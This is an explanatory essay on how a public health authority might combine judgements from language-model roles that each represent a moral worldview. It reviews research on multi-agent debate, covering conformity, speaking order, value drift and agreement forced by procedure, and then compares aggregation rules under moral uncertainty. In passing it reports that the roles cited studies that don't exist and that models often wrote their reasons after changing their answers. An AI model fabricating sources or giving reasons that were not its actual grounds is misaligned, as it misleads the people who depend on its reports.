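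The nurse's new vote looks like a reasonable response to a legal problem. But the post describes only one debate per panel, and two seats changed at once, so the adviser's presence may not account for every difference. The roles also sometimes cited studies that don't exist, and a false legal claim might have changed the same votes. In the health case, the authority should have a lawyer check any legal claim before it goes on the fact sheet.

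The third benefit is that discussion can produce new options. Someone might suggest a mobile clinic that costs half as much, which could help more than further argument about plans A, B and C. But proposing a new option doesn't require agreement among the worldviews, or even sharing their scores.

### Answering together or in turn

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared debates in which language models responded simultaneously with debates in which they took turns. They used the 1,000 posts that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated the posts in pairs. Each model gave one of five verdicts, for example that the writer was at fault or that nobody was, and explained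 it. A debate ended when the models agreed, or after four rounds. The researchers prompted the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change their answer merely to reach consensus.

In simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. Against Claude, it changed on 3.1 per cent of posts and Claude on 28.2 per cent. Against Gemini, it changed on 0.6 per cent and Gemini on 41.2 per cent. When Claude and Gemini debated each other, they changed about equally often, on 34.1 and 33.3 per cent. These percentages include posts on which the models agreed from the start. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed on only 33.9 per cent of posts, so Claude changed its verdict in about five-sixths of their disagreements and GPT-4.1 in about one-eleventh.

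When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to agree with the other speakers. Nearly 90 per cent of its debates with Claude ended in the first round if Claude spoke first, but only about 40 per cent did if GPT-4.1 spoke first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each earlier appearance of a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by 9.2. A verdict it would otherwise have given 20 per cent of the time would become about 70 per cent likely after one speaker had given it. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and only 1.03 for Claude.

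Newer models have replaced all three, so these numbers are probably out of date, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. But an authority that gives each role a different model should worry about the general pattern. If the model in the rights-based role rarely changes its answer and the other three often do, the rights-based worldview will gain influence because of which model was assigned to it. Changing the prompts may not fix this. When the researchers told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often, but they didn't reach consensus more often. GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible.

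The decision in the health case could also depend on which worldview speaks first. Suppose the other three worldviews move their scores 40 per cent of the way towards the first speaker's, and the authority then averages the new scores using its usual weights.

| First speaker | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent judgements) | 42.5 | 54.0 | 66.5 | C |
| Utilitarian | 65.5 | 32.4 | 63.9 | A |
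| Egalitarian | 29.5 | 72.4 | 67.9 | B |
| Rights-based | 25.5 | 72.4 | 59.9 | B |
| Care-based | 25.5 | 56.4 | 79.9 | C |

The worldview that speaks first gets its favourite plan, because it in effect takes 40 per cent of every other worldview's weight. If the utilitarian worldview speaks first, its real weight rises from 0.40 to 0.64, which is past the 0.625 at which plan A wins, although its published weight would still be 0.40. The 40 per cent figure is invented, and if the drift were only 10 per cent, plan C would win whichever worldview spoke first. But a simultaneous exchange avoids the problem of order, so the authority has no good reason to make the roles speak in turn.

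### When the values converge too

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also checked whether models that gave the same verdict relied on the same values. Another language model read each explanation and picked up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of values two explanations shared by the number that appeared in either. Two lists of five values with three in common would score 3/7, or about 0.43.

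They then looked at simultaneous debates that began with a disagreement. The similarity of the models' values rose by 30 to 60 per cent between the first and last rounds in debates that reached consensus, but by only 6 to 17 per cent in those that didn't. These are relative changes, so a similarity of 0.30 would rise to between 0.39 and 0.48 in the debates that reached consensus. Identifying values is partly subjective, and the lists from the model and a human judge had a similarity of only 0.53, but the difference between the two groups of debates is large.

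Claude and Gemini often took up the personal-liberty values that GPT-4.1 had used to argue against them. Shared values may have produced the agreement, but a model could also have changed its verdict first and then borrowed values to justify the new one.

This might be harmless for Sachdeva and van Nuenen's models, because nobody had told them to represent a particular morality, but it would be a failure for the authority's roles. If the egalitarian role begins to justify its scores by total life-years, the authority has a second utilitarian judgement in place of an egalitarian one. Seeing other roles' answers can have some effect even without any argument, as Xu and colleagues found with cultural roles.

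### Groups that become more utilitarian

A discussion can also move every participant in the same direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models on well-known moral dilemmas. In the solo condition, a model working alone rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree, then each gave a private rating.

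Groups were more willing than solo models to accept harm in personal dilemmas, where someone must hurt a person directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for groups. All six models shifted, but GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person and saves many.

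Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such cases. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences, with no loss of respect for moral rules. They found no single explanation for the shift in the models. Groups of GPT-4.1 became readier to break a rule when the benefits were large, while groups of QwQ seemed to give more weight to costs and benefits in general. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more favourable even to some decisions with the worst outcomes. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models were more willing in groups to accept direct harm.

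The researchers also suggest that groups become more impartial between strangers and people they know, but their evidence is inconsistent. They report a rise in impartiality across all the models together, while most of their estimates for individual models show a decrease. The study compares a solo judgement with the end of a six-round discussion, so some of the shift could come from repeated reconsideration and not from hearing other agents.

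In the health case, breaking a treaty is more like flipping a switch than pushing someone, and the authority's roles, unlike these models, have worldviews to follow. The authority therefore shouldn't assume that discussion will favour plan A. But if it uses one model for all four roles, it should check whether their views all shift in the same direction. If the rights-based role became more tolerant of broken promises in every discussion, whatever the facts, the cause would probably be the model rather than the arguments.

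### A moderator who drafts the compromise

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, gave a moderator much more control over the result. Their debates had three roles, all played by a language model: the person who must decide, the person most affected, and a third party. The full procedure has five stages:

1. Each role writes a statement that covers who has a stake in the decision, what each option would lead to and what remains uncertain, and then commits to a decision.
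2. The roles reply to one another.
3. Each role states its final position.
4. The moderator drafts a compromise, and each role accepts it, accepts it with a modification, or rejects it.
5. The moderator drafts a new proposal that addresses the requested modifications, and each role must either accept or reject it.

Cooper and Velásquez compared this with three simpler designs on five scenarios chosen for their conflicts of interest.

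| Design | Debates in which all three roles agreed |
|---|---|
| Debate, with a fixed list of possible actions | 6% |
| Debate, with new actions allowed and a moderator looking for a compromise | 9% |
| The moderator presents the compromise to the roles | 0% |
| The moderator adds the modifications and requires a yes or no | 95% |

The last figure is 78 of 82 debates. The researchers had planned 100, but 18 produced no compromise to vote on. In the other 82, the roles cast 246 votes, and only four were rejections. The researchers then tried 30 everyday dilemmas with two models, for a total of 60 debates. The roles agreed without a final vote in 22 of these, and 35 of the remaining 38 ended in a unanimous yes.

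One reading is that the moderator met the roles' objections. Nobody rejected the first compromise outright, but every role wanted something different changed. The new proposal addressed an average of 2.98 of the three requests, so the roles had good reason to accept it. The four rejections also fit this reading, because they came from roles whose interests the proposal damaged, such as the senior colleague in a case about a whistleblower at a drug company. Replacing the moderator with a stronger model made little difference.

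Alternatively, the procedure itself may have produced the agreement. Between the fourth and fifth stages, Cooper and Velásquez changed the proposal and also removed the answer "accept with a modification", which had been the obvious choice for any role with a remaining complaint. Since no role had rejected the first compromise, a yes-or-no vote on it might also have passed nearly every time. They don't report such a vote, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from better proposals and how much from removing that answer.

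Both readings are probably partly right, but the second alone makes 95 per cent a poor measure of how far the roles were satisfied. The health case shows how a yes-or-no vote can hide disagreement. If each worldview accepts any plan that it scores at 50 or more, plan C passes unanimously, even though three of the four worldviews prefer another plan. Cooper and Velásquez themselves warn that agreement reached by a procedure "is not stakeholder consent".

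An authority could distinguish between the two explanations with fairly little effort. It could hold the yes-or-no vote on the first compromise as well as the revised one. It could also give the roles a version that deliberately ignores one role's request. If that role still accepts, its vote provides very little information. As with PRISM's mediation phase, any compromise that passes is a new plan and needs fresh scores.

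### Agreement on questions with known answers

Most research on debate between language models uses factual questions, mathematics or computer code, where researchers can check whether discussion improved the answer. The results don't transfer directly to moral disagreements, but they show that unanimous agreement can be weak evidence that an answer is right.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same small model debate 2,400 questions, and repeated the experiment with two other models. Some of the questions are moral, but 1,700 have a reference answer. They also ran a reflection-only control, in which the agents reconsidered the same questions the same number of times without seeing one another's answers. The control separates the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking again.

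On questions with a reference answer, some groups began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous. The final answer was the one that two agents had given at the start in 73 to 83 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99 per cent of the groups that had initially disagreed were unanimous, against about 36 per cent with reflection alone. (This last comparison also includes questions without a reference answer.)

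Debate hardly improved accuracy. After three rounds, it beat a simple vote on the first answers by about one percentage point for two models, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of. Debate also made the agents agree unanimously on a wrong answer more often than reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones. This is 3 if their errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02–1.07 independent ones, and three reflecting agents to 1.70–2.10.

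The authority can't rely on the majority being right, as people often can on factual questions, because its majority depends on how it drew up the list of worldviews. If the discussion followed the initial plurality, it would choose the clinic with the original four worldviews, but it would choose screening if the consultant had first split the utilitarian worldview into three. The weights would make no difference in either case.

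Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found an even faster loss of disagreement. Seven models from different companies judged whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then over three rounds of debate. Some answers were unreadable, so Shu analysed only the 291 pieces with usable answers throughout. The models were unanimous on 39.5 per cent of these pieces before the debate and 95.2 per cent after one round, while the accuracy of the majority rose from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent.

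Before the debate, dissent was a useful warning, since at least one judge opposed 16 of the panel's 24 wrong decisions. After three rounds of debate, the panel made 22 wrong decisions, all unanimous.

Shu also asked the judges to reconsider their verdicts carefully without seeing any other answers. On the 280 pieces that could be compared across all conditions, this raised unanimity from 43.2 to 83.6 per cent, about four-fifths of the rise that debate produced. Showing the judges one another's verdicts without reasons produced about 92 per cent of the rise. So the arguments contributed very little, and most of the dissent would have disappeared even without discussion.

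Reflection had a much weaker effect in Batra and colleagues' experiment, where most of the groups that disagreed at first still disagreed after twelve rounds. The two experiments used different models, questions and instructions for reconsidering, so the authority can't use a figure from either and needs to run its own control.

### Conformity and good reasons

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of changed answers in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions independently. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers with reasons. Every condition started from the copy's first answer.

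The agents changed 37 per cent of their answers when they reconsidered alone. When an agent kept its answer after reconsidering alone, it switched to another agent's answer 29.3 per cent of the time after seeing the answers without reasons, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. In a further 487 cases, the agent switched to another's answer only when it could read the reasons.

| When the agent changed its answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
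|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| After seeing answers without reasons | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after reading reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In the table, conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled, while changes that depended on reasons did the reverse. One might have expected conformity to do the harm and reasons the good. A majority vote was right on 77.35 per cent of all the questions after either reflection or a full exchange of reasons, though the exchange used 57 per cent more text. Discouraging agents from adopting others' answers didn't clearly help either, because it prevented good changes along with bad ones.

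The reason an agent gives may also not be why it changed its answer. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among the answers that changed during debate, 48.5 to 65.4 per cent had already reached their final form at that point, compared with 12.6 to 35.4 per cent with reflection alone. Many of the explanations therefore came after the decision. Arguments still had an effect, since the models were influenced more by other agents' reasoning than by those agents' answers alone, including on questions about values.

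The authority has no answer key for the choice between screening and a treaty clinic, so it can't fill in the columns of Hao and colleagues' table. It can check whether a stated reason is true and whether it would matter under the role's worldview. Suppose the egalitarian role lowers its score for plan B because the clinic would mostly serve wealthy tourists. If that is true, the new score is warranted, even if the model wrote the reason after changing the score. If the only stated reason is that the other three roles make a strong case, the authority should restore the old score.

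### A procedure for the health authority

If no facts are disputed and nobody has a new plan, the authority can skip discussion and combine the first judgements. Otherwise it can use the following procedure. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, but each step guards against a problem that at least one of them found.

1. **Record the first judgements.** The authority saves each role's separate judgement before any role takes a second look, since reconsideration alone can remove dissent.
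2. **Share facts before opinions.** Each role lists the facts it relied on and any it thinks the others missed. A person checks these and corrects the fact sheet. If anything important changes, every role judges again separately, and the authority saves these scores too.
3. **Run a reflection-only control.** The authority starts a second copy of each role from the same judgement. This copy gets the same instructions and the same number of rounds as the discussion, but no messages from other roles.
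4. **Exchange objections simultaneously.** The roles see one another's arguments without scores, weights or favourite plans, so that they can't easily count supporters. Two rounds are probably plenty, given how quickly Shu's judges stopped disagreeing.
5. **Require a reason for each change.** The role must name the fact, objection or new plan that led it to change a score. Someone who holds the worldview then checks that the change follows from its approved description.
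6. **Send new plans back to the start.** Every role scores an amended plan separately, including roles that seemed to support it in the discussion.
7. **Keep the original dissent.** The authority keeps the scores from before and after the discussion and applies its aggregation rule to both. If the recommendations differ, it identifies the changes responsible and publishes the reasons for them.

Suppose the authority runs the care-based role 20 times and its average score for plan B starts at 60. The average falls to 40 after discussion, but only to 50 in the reflection-only control. About half of the 20-point fall would therefore have happened without any discussion, perhaps because the prompt was unclear or the first judgement was hasty. The discussion accounts for roughly the other ten points. If the role's only explanation for those ten points is that the other worldviews disagreed, the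 authority should add them back.

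## Combining judgements by adding scores or voting

The health authority now has its final scores and needs a rule for choosing one plan from four rows of numbers. It could follow a single worldview, count votes or add up the scores. The table applies the main rules of this kind to the original weights and scores.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heaviest worldview, given to its favourite | 0.40 | – | – | A |
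| Weighted vote for first choices | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | B |
| Ranked-choice vote, final round | 0.40 | 0.60 | out | B |
| Head-to-head contests won | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Borda count | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.15 | C |
| Weighted sum of scores | 42.5 | 54.0 | 66.5 | C |

### Following the heaviest worldview

Under My Favourite Theory, which follows the worldview with the most weight, the authority funds plan A. Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) argues that this rule gives consistent choices over time without comparing scores between theories. It also argues that the rule's main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way to make such comparisons or are vulnerable to a moral version of the money pump, a series of choices that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off than when she started.

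Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the rules in the Moral Parliament Tool, raises two problems. First, the favourite worldview may not be very credible. With a credence of 0.40 in utilitarianism, the director thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. Second, her uncertainty doesn't affect her decision, since she would fund plan A whether her credence was 0.40 or 1.

Gustafsson has since challenged the claim about consistency. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that the rule can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse, in expected moral value, according to every theory she finds at all credible. An invented case shows one way this could happen. Suppose the director has a credence of 0.55 in the utilitarian worldview and 0.45 in the rights-based one. Following the rule, she breaks a serious promise for a small gain in life-years, which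 is worth +1 on the utilitarian worldview and −10 on the rights-based one, each in its own units. She then reads a good book on rights, and her credences swap. Now the rule has her keep a trivial promise even though doing so loses many life-years, which is worth +1 on the rights-based worldview and −10 on the utilitarian one. The two choices add up to −9 on each worldview, so doing neither would have been better on both.

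Gustafsson adds that the same problem affects several other rules that avoid comparing theories, including the Borda count and a method that rescales scores to have the same spread. In the invented case, with only two worldviews and two options each time, both methods follow the worldview with more than half the weight, so holding a vote wouldn't be enough for the authority to avoid the problem.

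### Voting with rankings

In a weighted vote for first choices, each worldview's whole weight goes to the option it ranks first. Plan B gets 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 and wins. This is ordinary plurality voting, which ignores all rankings below first place. Rethink Priorities notes that when experts on voting held a vote on voting methods, plurality received no support.

Ranked-choice voting takes account of lower preferences by eliminating the plan with the fewest first choices and transferring its votes to those voters' next choices. Plan C, the only plan that no worldview ranks last, is eliminated first, with 0.15 of the vote. The care-based worldview's next choice is B, which then beats A by 0.60 to 0.40. Rethink Priorities gives a more extreme example, in which voters are split between seven favourites but all rank an eighth option second, and the eighth is eliminated first.

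Pairwise majority voting compares two plans at a time. Plan C beats A by 0.60 to 0.40, and it beats B by 0.55 to 0.45 because the utilitarian and care-based worldviews both prefer C to B. This makes C the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats every other one. Plan A, the choice under My Favourite Theory, loses to both B and C.

There isn't always a Condorcet winner. Suppose the egalitarian judge decides that the smaller version of both plans would help nobody properly, and moves C below A. A now beats C by 0.65 to 0.35, C still beats B by 0.55 to 0.45, and B still beats A by 0.60 to 0.40. An authority that followed the majority each time could go from C to A, from A to B and from B back to C, paying lawyers to redraft the contracts at every step. This is the kind of money pump that worries Gustafsson and Torpman. The Simpson–Kramer method can break the cycle by picking the option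 whose worst defeat is the narrowest, which here is B, with a loss of 0.10.

The Borda count gives points for position. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, an online interview, MacAskill explains the version that he recommends for theories that only rank their options. An option's score under one theory is the number of options ranked below it, and its total is the sum of those scores, each multiplied by the credence in the theory. With three plans, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0:

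- Plan A: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80
- Plan B: 0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.05
- Plan C: 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.15

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count implicitly turns rankings into quantities. It treats the gaps between first and second place and between second and third as equal, even if the theory doesn't define the size of either gap. He prefers a rule based on which options defeat others in pairwise comparisons.

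The result of a Borda count also depends on how many similar options are included. Suppose a second clinic plan is added, identical to B but with a slightly worse car park, so that every worldview ranks it just below B. Plan B now scores 2.05 and C only 1.70, so the authority builds B. No worldview ranks the new plan first, but it gives B an extra point from every worldview, while C gains one only from the two that rank it above B. Pairwise voting isn't affected, since C still beats both clinics by 0.55 to 0.45.

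Another weakness is tactical voting, since adherents of a worldview can conceal their true rankings. If the rights-based adherents falsely ranked C last in the Borda count, B would win with 1.05 points, against 1.00 for A and 0.95 for C. If the egalitarians also voted tactically, A would win with 1.25, and both groups would get the plan they like least. This may not be a problem for a single uncertain person. MacAskill argues, in a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, that a theory can't conceal its ranking, so anyone who misreported it would only be deceiving herself.

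Under approval voting, each worldview supports every plan it finds acceptable, so the result depends on what counts as acceptable. If a plan needs a score of 80, every worldview approves only its favourite and B wins. If 55 is enough, C wins with 0.80, against 0.60 for B and 0.40 for A. Rethink Priorities points out that approval voting suits worldviews that deal in permission and prohibition but can favour watered-down options, since an option that 50 per cent of voters find merely acceptable beats one that 45 per cent think is by far the best.

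These rules also differ in how much weight a worldview needs before the others stop mattering. Under My Favourite Theory, it needs only the largest share. In a vote for first choices, a ranked-choice vote or a pairwise vote, it needs more than half. In a Borda count with three plans, it needs more than two-thirds, because below that the other worldviews can still elect its second choice by all ranking that plan first. So if the utilitarian weight rose to 0.51, a vote for first choices would lead to value collapse, as My Favourite Theory does.

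### Adding the scores

The weighted sum multiplies each worldview's score by the director's credence in that worldview and adds the results. For plan C it is 0.40 × 60 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.15 × 100 = 66.5. It is the only rule in the opening table that uses the size of the scores. Philosophers call a theory's score for an option the option's choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons to choose it. They call the weighted sum expected choiceworthiness. Choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts, which an insurer handles by multiplying the cost of each outcome by its probability.

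MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this as the default rule. But in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill says that many philosophers, perhaps most, deny that what a person ought to do depends on her moral uncertainty at all. On their view, if the treaty matters most, the director ought to fund the clinic, whatever her credences are. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish the option that is right according to the true moral theory from the "appropriate" option, their term for the one that a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer. The director can't act on the true theory's answer without knowing it, so she needs to know which option is appropriate.

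A weighted sum requires a lot of information, and MacAskill and colleagues distinguish theories by how much of it they provide. An ordinal theory only ranks the options. An interval-scale theory also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. For example, the utilitarian worldview puts A 40 points above C, and C 60 points above B, so the smaller gap is two-thirds of the larger. A ratio-scale theory also has a meaningful zero. Some theories can't rank every pair of options, because they treat some values as incomparable.

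The authority can sometimes pick a winner without having every score. Suppose the rights-based judge ranks B first and A last but won't score C. C already has 56.5 points from the other three worldviews, and B's total is 54, so C wins with any rights-based score from 0 to 100. Before arguing over a doubtful number, the authority should check whether any plausible value would change the winner.

### Why the scores may not be comparable

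An interval-scale theory doesn't fix its own units. If the utilitarian judge had written 1,000, 0 and 600 instead of 100, 0 and 60, the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps would be the same. Taken alone, both rows express the same moral view. But multiplying the utilitarian scores by 10 changes the sums:

- Plan A: 0.40 × 1,000 + 2.5 = 402.5
- Plan B: 54
- Plan C: 0.40 × 600 + 42.5 = 282.5

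A now wins. It overtakes C once the multiplier passes 2.5. Adding 1,000 to every utilitarian score would not change the ranking, because each plan would gain the same amount. So the authority needs the worldviews to share a unit, but not a zero point.

It is hard to say what that unit could be. Two kinds of utilitarian might agree on the value of relieving a day of severe pain and measure everything else against it. Rethink Priorities thinks such comparisons may be possible between closely related worldviews, but reports that many philosophers are highly sceptical of them when theories have very different structures. For example, a utilitarian and a defender of treaty rights have no agreed way to convert a broken treaty into a number of life-years.

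The scale from 0 to 100 doesn't solve this problem, although it looks neutral. The authority designed the form so that every judge gives 100 to a plan that meets all of a worldview's demands. In doing so, it assumed, perhaps fairly, that meeting all of the utilitarian's demands is exactly as important as meeting all of the egalitarian's.

### Fanaticism

Now suppose the utilitarian scores are multiplied by 100 and the director is much less convinced by them. She cuts the utilitarian weight to 0.10 and raises the others in proportion, to 0.375, 0.30 and 0.225.

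- Plan A: 0.10 × 10,000 + 0.375 × 10 = 1,003.75
- Plan B: 0.375 × 100 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.225 × 60 = 81
- Plan C: 0.10 × 6,000 + 0.375 × 70 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.225 × 100 = 663.75

Plan A still wins by a wide margin. This is fanaticism, in which a worldview with little weight decides the outcome because the stakes are enormous by its standards. It is also a complete value collapse. Even if the other three worldviews all scored C at 100 and A at 0, A would win by 1,000 to 690. With their original scores, the utilitarian weight would have to fall to about 0.016 before A lost.

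Rethink Priorities gives the example of a very implausible view, on which cutting down a tree is as wrong as killing many people. Anyone who gives this view even a tiny credence and maximises expected choiceworthiness may try to save every tree. Maximin is even more vulnerable to such views, because it ignores credences.

One argument for letting a worldview with a small weight decide the result is that people insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen. A 10 per cent chance that a plan is a moral catastrophe is likewise a good reason to avoid it. But an insurer can look up what a house costs to rebuild, whereas the figure of 10,000 comes from the worldview itself, and anyone can describe a worldview with a figure of a million. The argument from insurance is weaker still if the weights measure representation, because a tenth of the residents shouldn't get their way every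 time just by saying that more is at stake for them.

Tarsney mentions another approach, stochastic dominance. One plan stochastically dominates another if, for every possible score, it is at least as likely to reach that score, and for some score it is more likely to. With the original numbers, B very nearly dominates A. B is more likely to score 100 (0.45 against 0.40) and to score at least 60 (0.60 against 0.40). But A is more likely to score at least 10 (0.65 against 0.60), because it gets 10 points from the egalitarian worldview. No plan dominates another in either the original case or the fanatical one, so a rule that rejected only dominated plans would avoid fanaticism by leaving the authority with all three plans and no recommendation.

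### Giving every worldview the same spread

The usual remedy is to convert each worldview's scores to a common scale before adding them. MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to one version, called variance voting, for interval-scale theories with no common unit. Variance voting divides each score by the standard deviation of its row. The utilitarian scores average 53.3, and the plans lie 46.7, 53.3 and 6.7 points from that average. The mean of the squared distances is about 1,689, so the standard deviation is its square root, 41.1.

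| Worldview | Standard deviation | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 41.1 | 2.43 | 0 | 1.46 |
| Egalitarian | 37.4 | 0.27 | 2.67 | 1.87 |
| Rights-based | 40.8 | 0 | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| Care-based | 41.1 | 0 | 1.46 | 2.43 |
| Weighted total | | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.66 |

C wins, as it did in the plain sum. Multiplying the utilitarian scores by 100 also multiplies their standard deviation by 100, so the table stays the same. In the fanatical case, with the utilitarian weight at 0.10, the totals are 0.34 for A, 2.07 for B and 1.76 for C. The clinic wins, as it would without the multiplication.

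The drawback is that a worldview's scores may be close because the plans really are almost equal by its standards. Suppose new evidence shows that all three plans save almost the same number of life-years, so the utilitarian scores are 50 for A, 50 for B and 51 for C. In the plain sum, B beats C by 11.1 points, because the utilitarian scores barely differ and most of the remaining weight belongs to worldviews that score B above C. After dividing by the standard deviations, C beats B by 0.55, because the one-point utilitarian difference now counts as much as a broken treaty.

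It can also make the result depend on plans that nobody would choose. Suppose the list includes a plan to close the city's main hospital, which scores −1,000 under the utilitarian worldview and 0 under the others. The utilitarian standard deviation rises to about 457, so the differences between the other three plans almost vanish for that worldview, and B overtakes C. An official who wanted the clinic could therefore get it by adding a very bad plan to the list. The authority can prevent this by measuring each worldview's spread over a large set of test plans chosen in advance.

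So equalising stakes is a reasonable fallback only when the authority has no idea how to compare them. MacAskill and colleagues likewise choose the rule according to the information available. They would maximise expected choiceworthiness where theories are comparable and use other rules where that expectation isn't well defined, such as voting for theories that only rank their options. The authority has to decide which of these situations it is in, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a treaty and a life-year are comparable.

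### Prohibitions

Rescaling doesn't help with prohibitions. If the rights-based judge considers plan A forbidden, a large enough benefit under another worldview can still outweigh its score of 0.

A score of −1,000 would take 200 points off A's total, but if the utilitarian scores were 100 times larger, A would still win, by 3,802.5 to 2,442.5. Large enough scores from other worldviews can outweigh any finite penalty, which isn't supposed to happen with an absolute prohibition.

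The alternative is a score of minus infinity. Plan A then loses if the rights-based worldview has any weight above zero, whether 0.20 or 0.0001, which is an extreme case of fanaticism. If plan C had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaching the treaty, its expected score would also be minus infinity. Once every plan carries some such risk, they all have the same score and the sum can't rank them.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) separates three stages that a single score combines. Moral evaluation rates how good or bad each option is. Moral assessment sorts the options into permissible and impermissible ones. Moral decision then picks from the permissible options or, if there are none, does something else, such as asking a human. The authority could follow this order, since its judges have already listed their deal-breakers separately. It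 would first remove any plan forbidden by worldviews with, say, half the weight, and then score the rest. Worldviews with only 0.20 of the weight forbid plan A, so it would stay under that threshold but be removed under a threshold of 0.15. The authority would no longer have to express a prohibition as a number, but somebody would still have to decide how much support a prohibition needs to rule out a plan.

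### Weights that change with the circumstances

If the weights differ between plans, the authority may choose a plan that every worldview considers worse, as the earlier comparison of plans C and D showed. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should still differ sometimes. People usually state their moral preferences about simplified dilemmas with known consequences. They argue that a machine in the real world, which may have to guess the consequences, should in that case give less weight to theories that depend on them.

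Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The left-hand room contains insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts, and the right-hand room contains an unconscious patient. The robot can deal with only one fire. It has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. It has a credence of 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows good general rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. This theory scores the left room 4 and the right room 3, so both theories rank the left room higher.

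The robot's computer is weak, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence behind any calculated score by 0.1. They don't apply this reduction to the two-level theory's score for the right room, because that score comes from a simple rule about saving lives. They then rescale the credences for each room so they add up to 1.

| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
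|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories rank left higher, which violates the weak Pareto principle. The general proof works the same way. Suppose every theory ranks one option above another, but some theory gives the lower-ranked option a higher number than a different theory gives the higher-ranked one. Here, the two-level theory gives the right room 3, while act utilitarianism gives the left room 1. If the weights can vary freely with circumstances, nearly all the weight can fall on the high number for the lower-ranked option and on the low number for the higher-ranked one, so the lower-ranked option gets the higher weighted total.

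Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a fault and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses in the total without any error in the arithmetic. In well-known admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people.

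But the robot seems to have put its doubt in the wrong place. It is unsure whether the blockade will last, which is a question of fact, but no less sure that consequences matter. If the blockade will probably end soon, the insulin is worth less, and the score for the left room should fall under both theories. It might fall far enough that the patient scored higher under one of them, and then choosing the right-hand room wouldn't override a unanimous ranking. Similarly, if the health authority doubts the forecast of life-years, it should correct the utilitarian scores without changing the weight it gives utilitarianism.

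### Consensus among several models

The authority may also need to combine judgements within one row, for example if it has asked several language models to apply the rights-based worldview. It could average the judgements. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives more influence to models it estimates to be reliable, then retrains those whose judgements differ from the combined one.

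The 42,501 dilemmas came from the same Reddit forum as those in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates. Each model scored each dilemma from 0 to 1 for how acceptable the conduct was under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The method assumes that every case has a hidden answer, either acceptable or unacceptable, and first estimates those answers from the scores. It then calculates how each model tends to score acceptable and unacceptable cases, uses this to improve the estimated answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. Models whose scores clearly separate the two kinds of case have more influence on the result.

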